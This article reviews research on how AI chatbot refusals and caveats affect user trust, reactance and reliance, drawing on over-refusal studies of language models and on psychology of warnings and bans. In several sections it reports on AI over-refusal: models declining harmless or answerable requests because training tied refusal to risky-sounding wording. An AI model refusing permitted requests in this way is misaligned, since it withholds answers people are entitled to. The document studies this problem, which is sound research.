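# How refusals and visible hedging shape user trust, reactance and reliance on AI

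## What are refusals, hedges and reactance, and how might they be linked?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer most requests but refuse some. A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request. Many answers include a caveat, which is any visible qualification, from "I'm not sure, but" within a sentence to the small print under the text box. Developers use refusals and caveats mainly to protect people from harm and to keep the system from presenting guesses as facts.

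Refusals and hedges might both backfire. Someone who feels blocked or lectured might get annoyed, ask a worse source, or learn to skip the warnings. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), a paper on training methods, says in its introduction that users who meet too many refusals become frustrated and may even come to resist the values the model is meant to protect. Psychologists call a reaction of this kind reactance, and they were studying it long before chatbots existed.

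Suppose a person who has been drinking has a headache and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take a painkiller. The answer depends on the painkiller. A small amount of alcohol with paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is usually safe, according to *How does paracetamol work?* from Britain's NHS, though the NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* adds that the drug may not suit people who binge drink or depend on alcohol. The US FDA's *Acetaminophen* warns of severe liver damage at three or more drinks a day, and *Mixing alcohol with medicines or drugs*, from Ireland's health service, the HSE, advises against drinking with paracetamol at all. For ibuprofen and related drugs, the NHS's *NSAIDs* allows normal drinking but warns that a lot of alcohol may irritate the stomach. Codeine and other opioids can affect breathing and kill when combined with alcohol, according to the same HSE page.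 A developer therefore has some reason to make the chatbot careful, even though the person has a good reason to want an answer tonight.

### The forms a refusal takes

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, a user study of refusals, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) sorted replies into five kinds, from a flat refusal to a complete answer. For the painkiller question, these replies might look like this.

| Kind of reply | Possible wording |
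|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." |
| Explained refusal | "I can't advise on that, because mixing alcohol and medicines can be dangerous and I don't know your medical history." |
| Redirection | "I can't tell you whether to take it, but a pharmacist can, and the leaflet in the packet covers alcohol." |
| Partial compliance | "Alcohol can interact with some painkillers. The risk depends on the medicine, how much you drank and your general health." |
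| Full answer with a caveat | "It depends which one. After a drink or two, a normal dose of paracetamol or ibuprofen is usually fine. Don't take codeine or any other opioid: with alcohol it can affect your breathing and can kill. If you've drunk heavily, drink every day or have liver or stomach trouble, ask a pharmacist first." |

The person learns whether to take the tablet only from the last reply. Partial compliance gives general information but leaves out the details that someone could act on. Because it contains no "I can't", a reader may not notice that anything is missing, but Zheng and colleagues still count it as a refusal.

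The label's meaning also varies between papers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "partial compliance" for a reply that provides only a recognisable part of what the user asked for. A reply that properly answered a question about paracetamol but declined to discuss codeine would fit this definition, while the vague reply in the table probably would not.

Li and colleagues also examined how current models refuse, giving 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and coding the replies. The models declined in 77% of cases. Nine in ten of those refusals were explicit, and 39% included a safer alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised ("I'm sorry, but") in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

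### Won't and can't

An AI system makes a policy refusal when its rules or values forbid the answer, and an inability refusal when it lacks the knowledge, evidence or capability to give one. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) based their catalogue of 16 refusal categories on this distinction. The "should not" categories include privacy, legality and explicit content, while the "cannot" categories include missing information, missing skills and things a text-only model can't produce.

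They found they could not make the categories mutually exclusive. If someone asks a text-only model for a graphic picture, the model has both a rule against drawing it and no means of doing so. Ordinary wording also makes it hard for users to tell which reason applies. "I can't give medical advice" sounds like inability, but the system may well have the relevant facts about paracetamol and be refusing because of a rule.

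Systems also differ in the reasons they give for refusing. Li and colleagues separate refusals in which the system cites its own guidelines from those in which it says the request itself is wrong, although both kinds are based on rules or values. On their harmful prompts, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited a lack of capability. The difference could matter to users, since an ethical reason implies that they were wrong to ask. However, these prompts were designed to be harmful, unlike the painkiller question. The closest category in their set, specialised advice, had one of the lowest refusal rates, at 47%.

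Inability refusals serve a different purpose. Language models sometimes hallucinate, giving plausible but false answers, and declining to answer is one way to prevent this. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the drawback with an earlier benchmark, in which a large Llama model had the lowest hallucination rate among the questions it attempted but wrongly declined 56.77% of the questions it could have answered.

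### Hedges, disclaimers and safety warnings

Caveats in AI replies can be hedges, disclaimers or safety warnings. A hedge expresses doubt about a particular claim, as in "I think paracetamol is fine after two beers, but I'm not certain." A disclaimer is a standard notice about the system's limits, such as the familiar "AI can make mistakes", and stays the same whatever the answer. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that chatbot products commonly rely on short disclaimers like this. A safety warning is about a hazard in the world, such as combining codeine with wine.

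The person with the headache can use the safety warning directly. The hedge is useful if it appears on uncertain claims and not on well-supported ones. The disclaimer can't help anyone choose between tablets, because it would appear whether the answer was right or wrong. Studies of "warnings" on AI output often test only one of the three, and a result for disclaimers may not hold for safety warnings.

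### Where refusals come from, and why there are too many

A language model first learns from a large amount of text, then goes through post-training, which shapes how it replies. Von Recum and colleagues describe the usual steps. People or other models write example requests with suitable replies, some of them refusals, and the model learns to imitate those replies. Raters then compare candidate replies to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of reply they prefer. In one influential early version, raters picked the more helpful and less harmful reply without a detailed list of what counted as harmful, so they decided that for themselves. In later versions, an AI does some of the judging, using written principles.

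Providers also run safety filters, separate from the model, that can block a request. In 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, an error message showed that a filter had done this. Phrasing the model's refusals more carefully won't soften these blocks.

Over-refusal means refusing a request that was harmless or that the system could have answered correctly. Researchers test for it with harmless prompts that contain risky-sounding words, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a good account of how it arises. One of its training examples pairs a refusal with a question about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. Most of the words in that question are harmless, but nothing in the example marks which ones warranted the refusal, so the model also partly associates "filing cabinet"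 and "explain the steps" with refusing.

To test this, they removed the crime from such questions, leaving requests like how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. An uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3 refused about 4% of these harmless rewrites before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When harmless examples with ordinary answers carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%, but only 45% of rewrites that strayed further from the original wording. One would expect that drop if the model had learned to associate refusal with the wording. These percentages can't be assumed to apply to commercial chatbots, because the study used small open models and a crude training method. But *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports a milder version of the same trade-off. Safety training got two open models to refuse more than 90% of harmful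 prompts, but models trained this way also rejected more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. A question containing both "drinking" and "pills" probably resembles some alarming training examples.

### Reactance, trust and reliance

Reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that seems threatened or removed, and people experience it as anger and counter-arguing. It follows a perceived threat to freedom, which is the sense that a message is meant to limit one's choice. Researchers measure this perceived threat separately, by questionnaire.

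*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces reactance theory to the psychologist Jack Brehm in 1966. Its best-known prediction is the boomerang effect, in which a message moves people in the opposite direction from the one intended. *Analysis and Psychoeducational Implications of the Behavior Factor During the COVID-19 Emergency* describes people becoming more prone to do exactly what someone has restricted. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a headache not to take a tablet. If she takes one as she had already planned, the message has merely failed, but if she had planned to go without and takes one because of the message, it has boomeranged.

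Researchers treat trust as an attitude, the belief that a system is competent and well-meaning, and reliance as a behaviour, acting on what the system says. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on the subject, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. A caveat that makes people less likely to act on any advice will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. A finding that reliance fell therefore can't be judged good or bad without knowing whether the advice was correct.

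People can distrust a system and rely on it anyway. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, one of whom called AI "terrible at math" but used it because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. The sample is tiny, but larger surveys fit the picture. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research group, polled 1,343 adults and found that 69% of those who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it at least a fair amount on health, so roughly three in ten had used it without much trust. Among everyone who had used AI for health, 65% said wanting quick advice was a major reason. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point that saving time or effort, like trust, can lead people to rely on AI. A drop in trust after a refusal therefore doesn't show that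 anyone has stopped using the system.

### Four links

The worry that refusals backfire combines four claims: people dislike the refusal, the dislike is reactance, the reactance leads them to a less safe source, and the reactance makes them discount later warnings that are accurate. Either of the last two would be enough for a refusal to backfire, and both could happen to the same person. Any of the four claims can be false while the others are true, and the share of people affected can shrink at each step. With invented numbers, if half of refused people were annoyed, a third of those felt reactance, and a tenth of those went to a worse source because of it, fewer than two refusals in a hundred would do harm this way.

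Dislike is the easiest of the four to establish, because researchers can ask users about it. It is also the least worrying, since a person who resents "I can't answer that" and gives the chatbot a poor rating may still call a pharmacist. Some refusals may cause little resentment, for instance when the system clearly lacks the information.

It is harder to tell whether the dislike is reactance, because a refusal both leaves the headache question unanswered and tells the person that she isn't allowed to have the answer. Lacking the answer would cause disappointment, while being forbidden it would cause reactance. Comparing a refusal with an outage would help, because an error page also leaves her without an answer but doesn't forbid anything. If both annoy her equally, reactance is not adding much. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists reluctance to change and concern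 about deception alongside threats to freedom as reasons people resist what someone tells them. A user who suspects the company of hiding something is concerned about deception. This suspicion is called perceived filtering, the belief that a system is withholding or slanting answers, whether or not it is.

Turning to another source after a refusal is called displacement. It causes harm only if the new source is worse than what the chatbot would have said. The packet leaflet isn't worse, though a confident stranger on a forum might be. Displacement also doesn't require anger, since a person who still has a headache and wants an answer may calmly search elsewhere. Evidence of displacement therefore doesn't establish reactance, or vice versa.

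The last link develops over time. A week later the same person, considering codeine after drinking a bottle of wine, gets a correct warning from the same chatbot and ignores it. Reactance could be the cause, since *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* lists disparaging the source among the known responses to a restriction. But she might equally ignore the warning because every earlier answer carried one, including the answers about vitamins, or because she has decided that the system is always overcautious for legal reasons. A politer refusal the week before might have prevented the anger, but it would not have removed the warnings from the answers about vitamins.

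## What do experiments on reactance show?

Most of the evidence on reactance comes from laws, health campaigns and laboratory tasks in which people tell other people what to do. It shows what triggers reactance and how strong it usually is, but it can't settle how people react to a chatbot.

### Brehm's theory

Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance begins with freedoms, the things people believe they can do, think or feel if they choose. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on the theory, that a person must know about a freedom and feel able to use it. Someone who never expected a chatbot to give medical advice loses no freedom when it declines to. Brehm expected people to feel reactance both when a pushy message threatens a freedom and when a ban eliminates it.

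He also expected reactance to grow with the importance of the freedom, and to be stronger when nothing else would meet the same need. For example, losing a favourite food should bother a hungry person more if there is nothing else to eat. In 1981 he and Sharon Brehm added that reactance should grow with the share of a person's freedoms under threat. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1970 study that supported this addition, a 1975 study that did not, and little since. Few researchers have tested whether reactance is stronger when there is no alternative.

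People can restore a freedom directly by doing the forbidden thing, which produces the boomerang effect. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, also lists indirect ways: wanting the thing more, disparaging the source, watching others do it, denying that there is a problem, or exercising a related freedom instead. If a chatbot tells the person with the headache not to take a tablet, she might decide that the chatbot is useless, or read forum posts by people who mix painkillers and wine.

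### The Miami detergent ban

On 1 January 1972, Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of phosphate laundry detergents to protect its water. Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, used the ban to test Brehm's ideas outside the laboratory. Seven to nine weeks after the ban began, interviewers questioned 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, where phosphate detergents were still on sale. All were middle-income mothers who had mainly used phosphate detergents over the previous six months. The women rated their usual phosphate brand on seven qualities, such as whiteness and stain removal, from 1 (poor) to 11 (perfect).

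The detergent makers had also accidentally split the Miami women into two groups. One leading manufacturer quickly brought out phosphate-free versions of all its brands, so its customers had to use a new product but could keep buying the familiar name. Other firms took months, so their customers had to change brands as well.

| Group | Average rating of phosphate detergent | Average rating of phosphate-free detergent |
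|---|---|---|
| Tampa, no ban | 8.0 | – |
| Miami, kept their brand | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Miami, had to switch brand | 8.6 | 7.0 |

Miami women rated the banned detergent higher than Tampa women did, as Brehm would have predicted. They were also less supportive of government action against water pollution. Within Miami, switchers and non-switchers rated the banned product equally well, but switchers rated the replacement almost a point lower. 71% of switchers thought the replacement cost more to use, compared with 30% of non-switchers. Mazis concluded that people had mostly directed their reactance at the product forced on them. He suggested that the women already liked their old detergent so much that their ratings of it had little room to rise.

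Nobody interviewed these women before the ban, so the two cities may have differed all along. Mazis also pointed out that using a weaker detergent could make the old one look better in hindsight. He therefore relied more on the comparison within Miami, where he had found no significant differences between the ratings of the phosphate-free brands. Even there, wariness of an unfamiliar box could explain the switchers' responses without reactance. Mazis made no prediction about residents who hoarded phosphate detergent before the ban or smuggled it in from neighbouring counties, because they might have been especially fond of it to begin with. Researchers who study users who go elsewhere after a refusal face the same problem.

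Reactance to a ban also tends to fade. Becker (2025), in a press release from the Technical University of Munich, describes research by Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm on smoking bans, seatbelt laws, speed limits and other rules. They had survey data from 49,674 people and ran six experiments with another 4,629, according to an abstract titled *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*. In the experiments, half the participants judged a rule that was about to start, and the other half judged the same rule as if it had been in force for a year. People objected much more to the upcoming rule. The researchers think people dwell on their own losses beforehand and on the benefits to society afterwards. However, a chatbot user may meet a new refusal every day, so this finding may reassure developers only slightly.

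### Anger plus negative thoughts

People can restore a freedom in many ways, so a researcher can blame reactance for almost any message that fails. Reynolds-Tylus complains that this explanation became too common. The Brehms wrote in 1981 that nobody could measure reactance directly, so researchers inferred it from what people did or liked afterwards, as Mazis did with the detergent ratings.

In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen ran experiments on flossing and student drinking to measure reactance. They tested whether it is only anger, only counter-arguing, both with separate effects, or a mixture in which the two effects are inseparable. The mixture model fitted best on both topics, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally. A 2013 meta-analysis by Stephen Rains, covering 20 studies and 4,942 people, supported the same model.

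Dillard and Shen measured anger by asking people to rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them. They measured negative thoughts by having people write down whatever was in their minds as they read. Research assistants then split these responses into separate thoughts, removed feelings and anything irrelevant, and counted the negative thoughts that remained. This is slow, and in many later studies researchers just ask people whether they criticised the message while reading it.

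Researchers measure perceived threat to freedom with four separate questions, including whether "the message tried to make a decision for me". They keep these separate because a message can annoy people for other reasons, such as bad grammar or an ugly font.

Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested whether reactance follows a perceived threat to freedom in a web experiment with 955 people. This sequence fitted the data better than the logical alternatives. Participants were responding to someone who wanted their advice, rather than to a campaign message. When the request was vague, those who thought the other person could have controlled the problem felt a greater threat to their freedom. Participants who felt more reactance gave worse advice. A hint can evidently provoke reactance, even without commanding language such as "must".

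Brehm defined reactance as a motivation, but Schumpe and Leander (2025) point out in *Rebels for a Reason* that the standard measure captures feelings and thoughts instead. It is still largely an assumption that an angry, argumentative reader also wants to regain a freedom.

### How strong is it?

The most recent averages come from *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025), which pooled 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Controlling language ("you must") produced more reactance than milder language ("you could consider"), with an average correlation of .20. The correlation was .21 for anger alone and .17 for negative thoughts. These effects are modest. A correlation of .20 means that someone who reads the controlling version will be more reactant than someone who reads the mild one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reactance was practically the same whether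 a message stressed the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined results on perceived threat from 35 health studies with 10,658 participants. The results generally fitted the expected sequence, in which controlling language leads to perceived threat, then reactance, then less persuasion. A single experiment, *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025), showed 190 Americans who weren't yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19 a mock tweet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those who read that they "MUST" get vaccinated scored 3.97 on a seven-point scale of perceived threat, compared with 3.09 for those who read a polite request, a difference equivalent to a correlation of about .3. Through its effects on threat and reactance, the forceful wording lowered attitudes to the vaccine by about a quarter of a point,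 also on a seven-point scale.

The link from reactance to persuasion is also weak. In Li and Shi's data, persuasion had a correlation of −.23 with anger and −.18 with negative thoughts. Both figures may overstate the effect on persuasion, because people who already opposed the advice would probably be angrier and harder to persuade. Even if they don't, multiplying the .21 link between controlling language and anger by −.23 gives an effect on persuasion, by way of anger, of about −.05. A single experiment would need thousands of participants to detect that reliably.

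Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that results differed widely across the studies that Ma and colleagues combined, and that the number of forceful features in a message didn't predict how threatened people felt. Some of the messages are also odd tests of the theory. One anti-drug experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe compared "It's your health, your body, your brain" with "Only complete idiots would do drugs". The second line probably made teenagers angry, but an insult would do that even if it didn't threaten their freedom.

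### Weaker persuasion or a boomerang?

A controlling message can be less effective than a polite one and still work better than no message. In an invented example, 50 people in 100 would get a flu jab without any reminder, 60 after a polite reminder and 55 after a bossy one. Reactance may explain the difference between the two reminders, but the bossy one would have boomeranged only if fewer than 50 people got the jab.

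A boomerang effect occurs when a message pushes people towards the opposite of what it asks. To detect one, researchers need either a group that gets no message or a measurement taken beforehand. The usual experiment compares only a controlling message with a mild one. *Examining the boomerang effect in promoting influenza vaccination* has this design despite its title, with 331 people reading controlling language and 317 reading a gentler version. Reich and Robertson (1979), in *Reactance and Norm Appeal in Anti-Littering Messages*, found that children at public swimming pools littered more after an explicit command not to than after an appeal to social norms. The command might still have reduced littering compared with no message. Press coverage tends to omit this distinction. *Ditch the directives*, a Hong Kong Baptist University press release about Li and Shi's meta-analysis, describes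 forceful language as driving audiences to do "the exact opposite" of what someone asks, which a comparison between two messages can't show.

Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, measured attitudes beforehand. They told pairs of women at Duke University that they would write essays on five political issues, and led each woman to believe that her partner would have the final say on which side to take. The two then went to separate rooms, where each received a note, supposedly from her partner, choosing the side the recipient already favoured. In the polite version, the partner would "prefer" that side "if it's all right with you". In the other versions, the partner had simply decided, either for the first essay alone or with the power to decide all five.

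After the polite note, the women moved 1.4 points further towards their original view on a 31-point scale. They barely moved when the partner decided one essay, but when the partner was to decide all five, they moved 4.2 points away from the view they had held minutes earlier. This is a boomerang effect, and it fits Brehm's idea that a threat to more freedoms arouses more reactance, but each group had only 30 women. Six years later, *The Effect of Implied Threats to Behavioural Freedoms* (Eyres, 1974), a master's thesis, used the same set-up, and the main analysis of its first experiment did not support the finding.

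The study also shows why counting people who move the "wrong" way can overstate reactance. In the high-threat group, 63% of the women moved away from their original view, but so did 30% of those who got the polite note. People's answers drift between questionnaires, so without the polite group, someone might have attributed the whole 63% to reactance.

Larger datasets show less evidence of reversals. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments, with 19,200 participants, that tested messages about the scientific consensus on climate change. Earlier studies had suggested that such messages provoke reactance in conservatives. Compared with a control condition, the messages shifted attitudes slightly in the intended direction. This average result rules out a general reversal, but some participants could still have shifted in the opposite direction.

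The language meta-analyses compare one message with another, so they can't be used to calculate how often a message boomerangs, moving people in the opposite direction from the one intended. The evidence suggests that reactance usually makes a message somewhat less persuasive rather than reversing its effect. Sensenig and Brehm wrote that this would often be the case, since a message may also contain good arguments or come from an expert.

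### Who reacts, and why the forbidden appeals

Some people seem to feel threatened more easily than others, which psychologists call trait reactance. They usually measure it with the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, which asks people how much they agree with statements such as "I find contradicting others stimulating". *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used an 11-item version. In a 2024 vaccination study that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, describing COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory rather than voluntary aroused more reactance only among people with high trait reactance. If refusals work the same way, a small group of users could be furious even when the average reaction is mild. Critics of the scales suspect that they may just measure how emotional people are, so a high score is weak evidence that someone especially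 values freedom.

Schumpe and Leander try to explain why forbidden things appeal to people. They treat behaviours as means to goals, and assume that the mental link between a behaviour and a goal has limited strength. In their account, people see a behaviour that serves two goals as less useful for each, but see one that serves one goal and damages another as more useful for the goal it serves. For example, the worse ice cream looks for a diet, the better it looks as a treat. A warning can therefore make a risky behaviour more attractive to someone who badly wants what it offers. Schumpe found a hint of this in a pilot study. After reading about the harm that a behaviour caused, people with a weak commitment to their goal became less willing to do it, and people with a strong commitment became more willing. However, a pilot study is weak evidence for such a counterintuitive idea.

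Researchers also disagree about how one threat affects reactions to the next, which matters for whether a refusal today could make a warning less effective next week. Siegel and Rosenberg proposed in 2025 that reactance makes people more sensitive to later threats, as long as it hasn't worn off. Schumpe and colleagues had argued in 2020 that an irritating first message can act as a decoy, because people vent their reactance on it and have less left for the next one. Both could be true under different conditions, but the spiral requires the second threat to arrive fairly soon, and most people would probably forget their annoyance about a painkiller within a week.

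### Reminders of choice and other remedies

The best-known remedy for reactance is the restoration postscript, a line at the end of a message reminding people that the decision is theirs. In a 2007 experiment by Miller and colleagues, adding "The choice is yours" made a health appeal seem less threatening. Adding "but you are free to refuse" to a request can also make people more likely to comply, according to research that Rosenberg and colleagues review.

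Reminding readers that they are free to choose can fail, or even backfire, when the rest of the message is already polite, perhaps because they wonder why anyone needed to mention it. The reminder can also be too short to help. By contrast, warning people that a message may annoy them works mainly when the language is mild, according to the literature cited in *Two Sides of the Same Quip*.

Jokes are even riskier. The same experiment on vaccine tweets tested one joking that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child needn't worry about what was in the vaccine. People who found the tweet funnier felt less reactance, but the joke also raised reactance by a separate route. That second effect was nearly twice as large, so the joke increased reactance overall. The researchers suspected that it made a public health agency seem flippant during a pandemic.

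Offering a choice of actions looks more promising. In a 2015 study, people felt less reactance to a cancer-prevention message that suggested sunscreen or protective clothing than to one that suggested a single option. Schumpe and Leander similarly recommend giving people another way to reach the goal behind the unwanted behaviour. In one of their examples, researchers lowered thrill-seekers' support for political violence by showing them a peaceful but exciting way to pursue the same cause.

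The Miami switchers also had a substitute that did the same job, but they gave it lower ratings. This may be partly because the law forced the substitute on them, whereas people in the cancer-prevention study could choose. A chatbot that refuses to discuss painkillers and suggests only a pharmacist is more like the detergent ban, especially if the pharmacy is shut. Adding "the choice is yours" to that refusal would not help much, because the chatbot has withheld the information the user needs to choose.

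## Do warning labels backfire?

People use "backfire" to describe three different outcomes of a warning label. The label may annoy people, even if they heed it. It may fail to change what they do. Or it may make them more likely to do what it warns against, which is called a boomerang effect. In research on tobacco, films, distressing material and false news, annoyance and failure are fairly common, but boomerang effects are rare. Most reported boomerang effects come from small or artificial experiments, and larger or more realistic tests have usually not reproduced them.

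### Cigarette warnings

A 2009 US law required pictures of smoking-related harm on cigarette packs. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2012 an appeals court said the government had not provided "a shred of evidence" that the pictures reduce smoking. At that point, few experiments had followed smokers long enough to find out.

Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, recruited 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina, who brought in their own cigarettes every week. For half the smokers, staff stuck a picture and a text warning over the top half of each pack, front and back. The other smokers got one of the old text-only warnings on the side of their packs. Over four weeks, 40% of the picture group tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group hadn't smoked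 for a week, compared with 3.8% in the text group. Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 participants and found that pictures did better than text on 20 of 25 outcomes.

The pictures did provoke reactance. *Negative affect, message reactance and perceived risk* (Hall, Sheeran and colleagues, 2018) analysed the same trial. Just after first seeing their label, smokers had said whether it annoyed them, tried to manipulate them or exaggerated the danger. The picture group agreed more, and smokers who agreed more had weaker plans to quit four weeks later. But the pictures also made people scared, disgusted and sad, and those feelings went with stronger plans to quit. On a standardised scale, the pictures raised quit intentions by 0.16 through these emotions and lowered them by 0.04 through reactance, which cancelled about a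 quarter of the emotional benefit. This may overestimate the effect of reactance, if smokers who never meant to quit were more easily irritated.

Cho, Thrasher and colleagues (2016), in *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?*, surveyed 4,072 smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States every four months. Smokers who were angrier about the warnings were more likely to avoid them, for instance by covering up the pack. But they were no less likely to try to quit over the next four months, and in some analyses they were slightly more likely to. Of the smokers who avoided the warnings, 59% later tried to quit, compared with 36% of those who didn't. The more plausible explanation is that smokers already worried about their health were more inclined to do both, not that covering up a picture helped them quit. Annoyance at a warning can be a sign that a smoker takes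 it seriously.

Brewer and colleagues compared two kinds of label, so their trial can't show whether either is better than no label. In *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors*, Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues (2025) included a group that saw no warnings. They randomly assigned 1,029 American users of small cigars to one of three groups for three weeks. Two groups regularly viewed mock packs online, one with graphic warnings and the other with text-only warnings. The third group only answered questions about their smoking.

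| Group | Intention to quit (1 to 4), before | After | Tried to quit in the past week, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic warnings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 24% | about 40% |
| Text-only warnings | 2.2 | 2.5 | 19% | about 30% |
| No warnings | 2.3 | 2.6 | 16% | about 30% |

Intentions to quit rose most in the group that saw graphic warnings. Quit attempts were also highest in that group at the end, but they had started higher, and the increase wasn't significantly larger than in the group with no warnings. The text warnings apparently had no effect. People who saw them skipped or stubbed out slightly fewer cigars than people who saw no warnings, but the differences were small enough to be chance, so they don't show that the warnings backfired. The trial was a hard test for the text warnings, because participants in all three groups said they usually saw warnings on the real packs they bought.

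Smokers can also respond in ways that have little to do with quitting. UC San Diego's *Graphic Warnings on Cigarette Labels Led Smokers to Hide Packs* describes a trial in which smokers hid packs with graphic labels 38% more often but didn't otherwise change how they smoked. They stopped hiding them when they went back to ordinary packs. The trial paper, *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers*, reports that they used the graphic packs for three months and that the images, such as a gangrenous foot, were licensed from Australia. This result is less encouraging than that of Brewer's four-week trial, and it leaves some doubt about how long the extra motivation to quit lasts.

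The tobacco studies are most relevant to safety warnings within a chatbot's answer, such as "don't take codeine after drinking". They suggest that such a warning can work even if it irritates people. They are less relevant to refusals. Many smokers want to quit, so a warning supports that goal, whereas a refusal doesn't help the person with the headache do anything she wants to do. A chatbot user can also open a different chatbot, while smokers in Brewer's trial couldn't avoid the labels by changing brands because staff labelled whatever they brought in.

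### Age ratings and forbidden fruit

Age ratings are closer to refusals than warning labels are, because they mean that some people shouldn't have the product at all. Psychologists call it the forbidden fruit effect when a restriction makes something more attractive, and the tainted fruit effect when it makes it less attractive.

The best-known evidence for the forbidden fruit effect comes from Brad Bushman and Angela Stack's 1996 experiments on violent television films. In the main design, 360 American college students read one-paragraph descriptions of twelve invented films, and warnings about violence made the violent films more appealing. *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) lists nine experiments, including this one, and seven found at least some sign of the effect. In a 1992 experiment from the list, 65 students ranked nine rock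 albums by appeal. Students who read that a particular album was the only one "declared legally obscene in Great Britain" ranked it higher than the other students did.

Bushman and Joanne Cantor combined the available studies in 2003 and found that ratings and warnings put off children under about 8 and adults over about 22, but attracted people between those ages. The average effect was modest among males (0.25) and practically zero among females (0.003).

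Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the design of the experiments had produced much of this. Participants usually saw only a short description of a film, next to a warning in capital letters surrounded by asterisks. In a shop, a child sees a full cover with a small rating symbol in the corner. The researchers therefore showed 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, the real covers of little-known DVDs and games. They varied the age rating and whether the cover carried symbols for violence, sex and bad language.

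The age ratings made no difference to how attractive pupils found the products. On a ten-point scale, pupils gave an average of 6.01 to products they were too young for, 6.02 to products they were old enough for and 6.00 to products without a rating. The content symbols lowered the younger children's average slightly, from 6.45 to 6.12, and had no significant effect on the teenagers. The researchers found no forbidden-fruit effect even among the 270 pupils who scored high on both rebelliousness and thrill-seeking, who should have been the most likely to show one.

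The pupils may have overlooked the small symbols, although the younger children must have noticed some of them, because they liked the products less. An earlier Dutch experiment with 310 children used the same rating systems but only written descriptions, and it found a forbidden fruit effect. The realistic covers are therefore the most likely reason for the different result.

These findings are only partly reassuring about refusals. A user who is refused knows almost nothing about the missing answer, and the restriction takes up most of the reply. That makes a refusal more like Bushman and Stack's descriptions than like a DVD in a shop, where the customer can look at the cover. On the other hand, students reading about an invented film had little reason to want it until the warning caught their interest. Someone who asks about painkillers already wants the answer, so a refusal has less room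 to make it more attractive. Neither these nine experiments nor the Dutch one with real covers tested what happens when someone tries to get a film and can't. Participants only said how appealing they found the films.

### Trigger warnings

A trigger warning tells people that they are about to read or see something distressing. Supporters hope it helps people prepare themselves or avoid the material. Critics worry it encourages avoidance and makes people more anxious.

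Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet combined a dozen studies in a 2023 meta-analysis and found little support for either side. Warnings didn't make people less upset by distressing material or affect how well they understood it, but did make them more uneasy while waiting for it. Warnings usually had no effect on whether people avoided the material, but under some conditions they made people more likely to choose it.

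Individual studies also found that warnings made little difference. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes six studies by Sanson and colleagues in which people responded much the same to stories and film clips with or without a warning. In another study, from 2017, 123 undergraduates read a passage about physical and sexual assault after a positive, negative or neutral warning. Whichever warning they received, they were most distressed right after reading and less so two days and two weeks later.

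Trigger warnings therefore mostly fail to help, and they cause some extra unease. This unease differs from reactance, because people can dread a story without feeling that anyone is limiting their choices. Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024), in *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, found that German students were nonetheless fairly positive about the warnings and wanted teachers to use them, although their beliefs about what the warnings do didn't match the evidence well. Because people can like a label that doesn't help them, their ratings of a label or a refusal are weak evidence about its effects.

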